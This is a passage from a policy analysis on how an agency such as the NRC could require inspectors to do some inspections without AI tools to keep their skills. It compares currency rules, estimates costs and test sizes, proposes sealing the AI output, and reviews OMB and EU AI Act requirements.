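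## How a minimum for unaided inspections could be set

Nobody appears to have measured how much unaided practice an inspector needs, so an agency that wanted a minimum would have to base its structure on existing currency rules and choose the number by judgment. The table compares the main rules, including one for the medical physicists who check mammography clinics' equipment.

| Who | What counts | Period | If missed | Way back | Does tool use matter? |
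|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC operations inspector | 72 hours of courses | 3 years | Stops inspecting alone unless a supervisor finds her proficient | The missed training, plus anything her managers add | No |
| NRC operator licensing examiner | 1 complete operating test | Calendar year | Needs an assessment | A complete test under a chief examiner, plus a refresher after 24 months' inactivity | No |
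| NRC cybersecurity inspector | 1 week of cyber inspection | 3 years | Same as operations inspector | Missed requirements or an approved alternative | No |
| Federal bank examiner | No published count | None | None published | None published | No published rule |
| Pilot carrying passengers | 3 takeoffs and landings | 90 days | Cannot carry passengers | Make the missing landings | Partly, because she must be at the controls |
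| Pilot using night vision goggles with passengers | Goggle tasks, including 3 switches to unaided flight and back | 2 calendar months | Cannot use goggles with passengers | Repeat the tasks or pass a check | Yes |
| Mammography reader | 960 examinations | 24 months | Cannot read alone | Up to 240 supervised readings | Apparently not |
| Medical physicist | Surveys of 2 clinics and 6 machines | 24 months | Cannot survey without supervision | Enough supervised surveys to reach the totals | Not mentioned |

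Only the goggle rule requires people to practise without the tool they normally use. The other rules are more useful as models for setting the number of inspections required, the period in which they must be done, and how inspectors regain currency after a lapse.

Of these groups, the physicists do the work most like an inspector's, because they visit a site and judge whether its equipment and quality checks are good enough. The eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* lets a physicist count toward her total only one survey of the same clinic in any ten months, and only one of the same machine in any 60 days. A minimum for unaided inspections would need a similar limit, because otherwise an inspector could do all of hers at the plant she knows best.

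### Which steps must be unaided

The skills most at risk are choosing what to inspect, reading the records and judging how serious a problem is. AI tools have changed the physical walk around a plant very little, so there is no urgent need to protect it. Drafting matters less, at least for experienced staff, because an editor can fix a badly written finding but can't add one the inspector never noticed.

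An agency could therefore count an inspection as unaided if the inspector did those three steps without any tool on a published list. She could still use AI to tidy her prose after recording her findings. She would also have to work from the original records. If the plant's staff had used a chatbot to summarize their problem reports and Ruth Hallam read only the summary, she would be relying on an AI tool even if she used none herself.

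The agency could count batches of records instead of whole inspections, such as 100 problem reports read unaided. Batches are easier to schedule and compare. But an inspector who reads a batch outside an inspection doesn't practise connecting a puzzling entry with something she sees at the plant the next day. Whole inspections provide that practice but require more resources.

### A count or a share

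For an inspector who does 20 inspections a year, a minimum of two unaided inspections and a minimum share of 10% require the same amount of unaided work. If her inspections fell by 38%, the same percentage as the NRC's cut in baseline hours, she would average 12.4 a year.

| Inspections a year | A 10% share requires | A count of 2 amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10% of her work |
| 12.4 | 1.24 | 16% of her work |
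| 5 | 0.5 | 40% of her work |

A minimum set as a share of inspections requires fewer unaided inspections when an inspector does fewer inspections overall, which is when she is getting less practice of every kind. It also produces fractions, so the agency would have to decide whether 1.24 inspections means one or two. A manager could also bring an inspector into compliance by cancelling some of her assisted inspections. A fixed count avoids these problems but places a heavy burden on part-time inspectors. The third inspector in the table would do two-fifths of her work without the tool.

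Whether the minimum should be a count or a share of inspections depends partly on why skill declines. If inspectors forget how to do a task they rarely perform, the number of times they do it should matter most. If they come to depend on the tool through routine use, the share may matter more, because someone who does 40 assisted inspections a year has more chances to form that habit than someone who does ten. The research on endoscopists can't yet settle this. A count is the safer choice for now because it preserves some unaided practice when workloads fall, and an agency could lower it for part-time staff.

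The minimum also needs a rule on spacing, because a count per calendar year could leave gaps of almost two years between unaided inspections. The NRC's yearly test for examiners can leave gaps of the same length. Requiring one unaided inspection in each half of the calendar year would keep every gap under 12 months.

### What it would cost

Requiring unaided inspections adds the time the tool would have saved. If an assisted inspection takes 40 hours and an unaided one takes 60, two unaided inspections a year add 40 hours per inspector. That is 5% of the 800 hours an inspector would spend on 20 assisted inspections, or 8% of the 496 hours for 12.4. An agency with 100 inspectors would need 4,000 more hours a year, roughly two full-time posts.

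These figures are assumed, and the cost is sensitive to them. It would double if unaided work took twice as long, and unaided inspections would cost nothing extra if the tool saved no time. With a 10% share of unaided inspections, the agency would lose about a tenth of the tool's total potential savings, however much it saves per inspection.

A minimum counted in batches would take less time to meet. At three minutes a report, four batches of 100 would take Hallam 20 hours a year, minus the time she would have spent reading the tool's summaries.

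### Practice is not proof

After two unaided inspections, an agency knows that Hallam has practised, but not how well she inspects. To measure that, it would have to know which defects were present. It could seed test records with known defects and count how many she detects.

Such a test needs to be surprisingly long. Suppose a competent inspector detects 80% of seeded findings, and the agency wants to notice if one has slipped to 65%. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly failing someone who is still at 80%, and wants an 80% chance of catching someone who has fallen to 65%. With the usual normal approximation, the number of seeded findings is:

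n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.658 + 0.402 = 1.060. Dividing by 0.15 gives about 7.06, and squaring that gives 49.9, so the test needs about 50 seeded findings. The agency would fail anyone who missed 15 or more. Calculated exactly, the chance of wrongly failing a good inspector is about 6%, and the chance of catching a weakened one is about 81%.

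| Detection rate has fallen from 80% to | Seeded findings needed per person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 65% | 50 |
| 70% | 109 |

The approximation is rough for a number as small as 13, but it clearly shows that a short test can detect a large loss of skill, while detecting a moderate loss requires a long test.

If one report in 20 contained a seeded finding, a test with 50 seeded findings would need 1,000 reports and take 50 hours, longer than the 40 extra hours for two unaided inspections. A test with ten would take only ten hours but would misjudge many inspectors. If the agency failed anyone who caught six or fewer, it would wrongly fail about 12% of inspectors who still caught 80% of findings and pass about half of those who had fallen to 65%.

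Real inspections would take even longer to provide the same evidence. If each inspection included three problems that a good inspector should notice, an inspector who did two a year would have six chances annually and need more than eight years to reach 50. Even then, nobody would have a full list of what she had missed. An agency therefore can't use a currency count to certify an individual's proficiency, and it would mislead the public if it presented the count as a certificate.

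#### Pooled results

Agencies can learn more by combining inspectors' results. If ten inspectors are each tested on five seeded findings, the agency has 50 results, enough to notice a fall in the group's average from 80% to 65%, provided the inspectors read different reports. If they all read the same five, a single obscure report could distort the average. The average can also hide one weak inspector, since nine who score 85% and one who scores 35% still average 80%.

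Pooling is most useful for testing whether practice works. An agency could randomly assign half its inspectors to one unaided inspection a year and half to four, then test both groups. To detect a difference between 80% and 65%, each group would need about 107 seeded findings, which 20 inspectors could cover with six each. Adding more would be wise because each inspector's results tend to be similar. If the true difference were only five points, each group would need about 860. A small agency would have to run the trial for years or join with others.

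#### Good test cases

Old inspection files are the obvious source of test cases, since some of the problems in them later came to light. The agency would have to remove the names and dates, and replace the cases often enough to keep inspectors from passing on the answers. It would also have to score false alarms, because an inspector could catch every seeded finding by marking all 1,000 reports as serious.

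The FAA's warning about familiar exercises would apply to a test in which every seeded finding was a leaking valve. The FAA also advises airlines to identify which manoeuvres pilots should practise only in a simulator. Inspectors would likewise need simulated cases to practise handling problems they cannot count on meeting in a normal year, such as a plant that has falsified its records.

### Preventing easy and empty practice

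It is better to draw the unaided inspections at random from each inspector's schedule than to let inspectors choose them. Given the choice, many would pick short inspections at well-run plants, and their managers might encourage it because those take the fewest hours. Management could exclude some inspections from the draw, for example after a serious event at a plant, but it should do so in writing beforehand. If it excluded every difficult inspection, inspectors would practice unaided only on easy ones.

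Random selection would also help the agency measure what the tool contributes. With 100 inspectors, the agency would have about 200 unaided inspections a year to compare with 1,800 assisted ones. Because the unaided inspections would be chosen at random, the difference in problems found per inspection would be a fairly reliable measure of the tool's contribution.

The other main safeguard is to seal the AI tool's output. The tool runs on the same records, but the inspector can't see the results until she has entered her own time-stamped findings. She then checks every difference between the two. Sealing the output makes it hard to fake an unaided inspection, and the comparison gives the inspector feedback she would rarely get from the plant. It also shows what the tool missed and she caught.

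Sealing has weaknesses. An inspector who knows that the tool will check her work may concentrate less, as people reading mammograms did when they expected a computer to help. The agency could reduce this risk by recording her findings before she opens the output and discussing them with her afterwards. Sealing also works less well for choosing targets. Hallam can write down the ten pumps she would inspect before seeing the tool's ten, but she may not have time to inspect every pump on both lists and find out which list was better.

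And because she and the tool could miss the same fault, the agency would still need occasional rereading by a colleague, or seeded findings.

### Missing the minimum, and making it up

Because the agency, not the inspector, schedules inspections, it should share the duty to meet the unaided minimum. Charter aviation works this way. The eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* bars a pilot without three recent takeoffs and landings from flying passengers as captain, and it bars the operator from using her as one. If Hallam missed an unaided inspection because her division cancelled it, the division should have to explain why.

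The penalty in the goggle rule, losing the tool, would suit inspectors badly. Instead, a colleague who is up to date could reread the records for Hallam's inspections. This would protect the public and give her manager a reason to schedule the missing inspection, since each week of delay would take up more of the colleague's time.

The requirements for regaining currency could depend on the length of the gap in unaided work. The FAA advises airlines to plan for how pilots regain manual skill after both short and long absences. After a six-month gap, one unaided inspection with a sealed comparison would probably be enough for an inspector. After two years, the agency could reasonably add a set of test cases and some supervised work. It could also cap the amount of make-up work, as the FDA does for mammography readers.

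### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration, and its numbers are not recommendations. No agency has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it would preserve skill.

1. Each full-time inspector does two unaided inspections a year, one in each half.
2. In an unaided inspection, she chooses the targets, reads the original records and judges the significance of problems without any tool on the agency's list.
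3. A planning office draws the inspections at random, leaving out those that management has excluded in writing beforehand. The two can't be at the same plant.
4. The agency runs its AI tool on the same records. A colleague holds the output until the inspector has entered her findings, but tells her at once if it points to an immediate danger.
5. She opens the output before leaving the plant and checks every difference.
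6. One of the two inspections can be a simulated case if she has had too few real ones.
7. If she misses one, a colleague rereads the records for her inspections until she has made it up. After two years without one, she must also complete a set of test cases.
8. The agency publishes the pooled results and reconsiders the number after three years.

Suppose the draw in March 2027 selects Hallam's May inspection. She reads the problem reports by hand, chooses eight pumps and valves, and enters four findings on the Thursday afternoon. She then opens the tool's output, which contains three of the four, plus a relief valve that has failed twice in the same way. On Friday morning she goes back to look at the valve and adds it to her findings. The tool left out her fourth finding, about a missing inspection tag, and this omission is reported to the people who maintain the tool. The inspection takes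 61 hours instead of 40. One case is not enough to judge whether Hallam reads records well, but she now knows about a type of failure that she tends to overlook.

### Objections

**Unaided inspections would make plants less safe if AI helps inspectors find defects.** Suppose inspectors detect 90% of defects with AI and 80% without it. In 200 unaided inspections a year, with three defects in each, they would miss 120 defects instead of 60.

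Sealing the output answers most of this objection, because the inspector still gets the tool's help before she finishes. The delay is a few days, and the colleague who holds the output can release it early if something is urgent. The inspector may still choose poor targets. If Hallam spends the week on eight pumps and valves that the tool would have ranked low, she will learn this on Thursday, too late to inspect eight others. An agency worried about this could let the tool choose the targets and require unaided work only for reading and judging.

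**Some inspectors would treat the minimum as box-ticking.** A time stamp can't make anyone concentrate, and a bored inspector could skim 300 reports and record whatever she noticed. The sealed comparison would at least expose a very poor effort, which a log of completed inspections would not. But if managers cared only about whether staff had met the minimum, inspectors would soon learn that the comparison didn't matter. Better drafting of the rule can't fully solve this problem.

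The objection that agencies can't spare the hours is strongest where an agency adopted AI because it had already lost staff, as the FDIC and the OCC have. There, 40 hours per inspector may mean one fewer inspection. But on the assumed figures, the tool saves each inspector 400 hours a year, so an agency that can't spare 40 is already using all the time saved and could not keep up its inspections if the tool failed. Unaided batches, at 20 hours a year or less, would be a reasonable fallback for such an agency.

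Professions often give up skills, and an agency should be willing to leave some tasks to software for good. Calculating ratios is a likely candidate, because software does it reliably and anyone can check a sample. But somebody still needs to be able to recognise a serious problem in a stack of routine reports, to tell whether the tool has missed one. If the sealed comparisons found no missed problems for years, the case for keeping that skill would weaken.

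Nobody knows how many unaided inspections are enough. The FAA's objection to quotas for manual flying applies here too, since an agency that required two inspections a year would have no scientific evidence for that number. Two might be far too few. If AI caused the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, it did so even though they worked unaided nearly half the time.

The FDA's mammography minimum shows that an agency can apply a minimum without proof, but also that an arbitrary number can last for decades. The best response is to treat the first number as an experiment, with two groups and a date for reconsidering it. The NRC would not need a new mission to do this, because one stated purpose of its qualification chapter is already to evaluate whether its training and qualification process works.

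### Tests, specialists and rotation

Setting a minimum for every inspector is only one way for an agency to maintain unaided skill. The figures below are for 100 inspectors who each do 20 inspections a year, under the same assumptions as before.

| Option | Extra hours a year | What the agency gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unaided inspections each | 4,000 | Everyone has practised within the past year | Does not show who is proficient |
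| A yearly test with 13 seeded findings each | 1,300, plus writing the cases | Reveals severe loss of skill | Covers only reading at a desk |
| Five specialists who never use AI | 2,000 | A few people in constant practice | Little capacity, and easily lost |
| Three months without AI in every 30 | 4,000 | Ten people working unaided at any time | Gaps of 27 months |

With tests alone, an inspector could keep her skill in whatever way suited her, and the agency would intervene only if she did badly. Reading 260 test reports would also give her some practice. But 13 seeded findings would be too few to detect many moderate losses of skill, and a test on paper is weak evidence of whether she would have gone to look at the valve.

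A specialist team would be the best choice for checking the tool, but it would be much less useful in an outage. The agency would normally complete about 115 inspections in three weeks, while five specialists doing nothing else, at 60 hours an inspection, would complete ten. The specialists could also resign, as the accounting firm's appointed expert did.

Rotation requires the same number of unaided inspections as the minimum, since five every 30 months average two a year. It concentrates them in three months, which might suit a skill that takes a few weeks to come back. Van de Sande and colleagues proposed something similar for hospitals. The disadvantage is that an inspector would do no unaided work for the other 27 months.

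An agency could also combine these options. Inspectors could take turns on a team that rechecks assisted inspections without aids, so the same hours would provide both audits and practice. A short yearly test for everyone else would identify anyone whose skill had dropped sharply between turns. This looks better than a flat minimum for an agency with 100 inspectors, but an agency with eight could hardly staff such a team and would find a flat minimum simpler.

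### What the law requires of people who oversee AI

The US Office of Management and Budget set out how federal agencies should manage their own AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum is addressed to all executive agencies, including independent regulators such as the NRC. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, health and safety or critical infrastructure.

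Agencies that use high-impact AI must give the people who operate it enough periodic training, assessment and oversight "to interpret and act on the AI's output". The training must be specific to the tool. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm if the AI goes wrong. If a tool doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it, unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

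None of the memorandum's minimum practices requires anyone to be able to work without the tool. An inspector could satisfy the training requirement by learning how the tool ranks reports and its common errors. But the duty to stop using a failing tool is hard to carry out safely if nobody can take over, so an agency could reasonably cite it as grounds for unaided practice. The memorandum also requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible. Sealed comparisons would produce evidence for that monitoring, some of which an agency might have to pay for anyway.

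These requirements may not apply to many inspection tools. Under the memorandum, AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it, and an agency could argue that its inspectors decide while the tool only summarises. But if Hallam reads only the summary, then the summary is a principal basis for her decision, however the agency describes the tool in its inventory. So the less skill inspectors have without the tool, the harder it is for an agency to claim that the tool only assists them.

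European law has recently become less demanding about staff's AI literacy. The EU's AI Act originally required organisations that use AI to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that since July organisations must instead take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, which is still more than a voluntary commitment. The duty covers public authorities, including inspectorates.

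The Act defines AI literacy as being able to deploy AI in an informed way and knowing its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A supervisor could be highly literate in this sense and still be unable to read a loan file. For high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 goes further and requires users to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not specify whether competence to oversee a tool includes being able to do the tool's task, though one could argue that it does. The July amendments also postponed the main high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, and a tool that summarises inspection records may not be high-risk.

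An agency that wanted unaided practice would probably have to require it in its own rules. At the NRC, where the requirement was placed would affect who had to meet it. Under Appendix D1, the NRC normally exempts people who have already qualified from new post-qualification courses, so a minimum added there would not apply to current inspectors by default. Refresher requirements apply to everyone who wants to stay qualified, and the responsible programme office can already order extra refresher training where it has identified gaps in performance. It could use that power to test unaided reading in a few regions before the chapter was rewritten.
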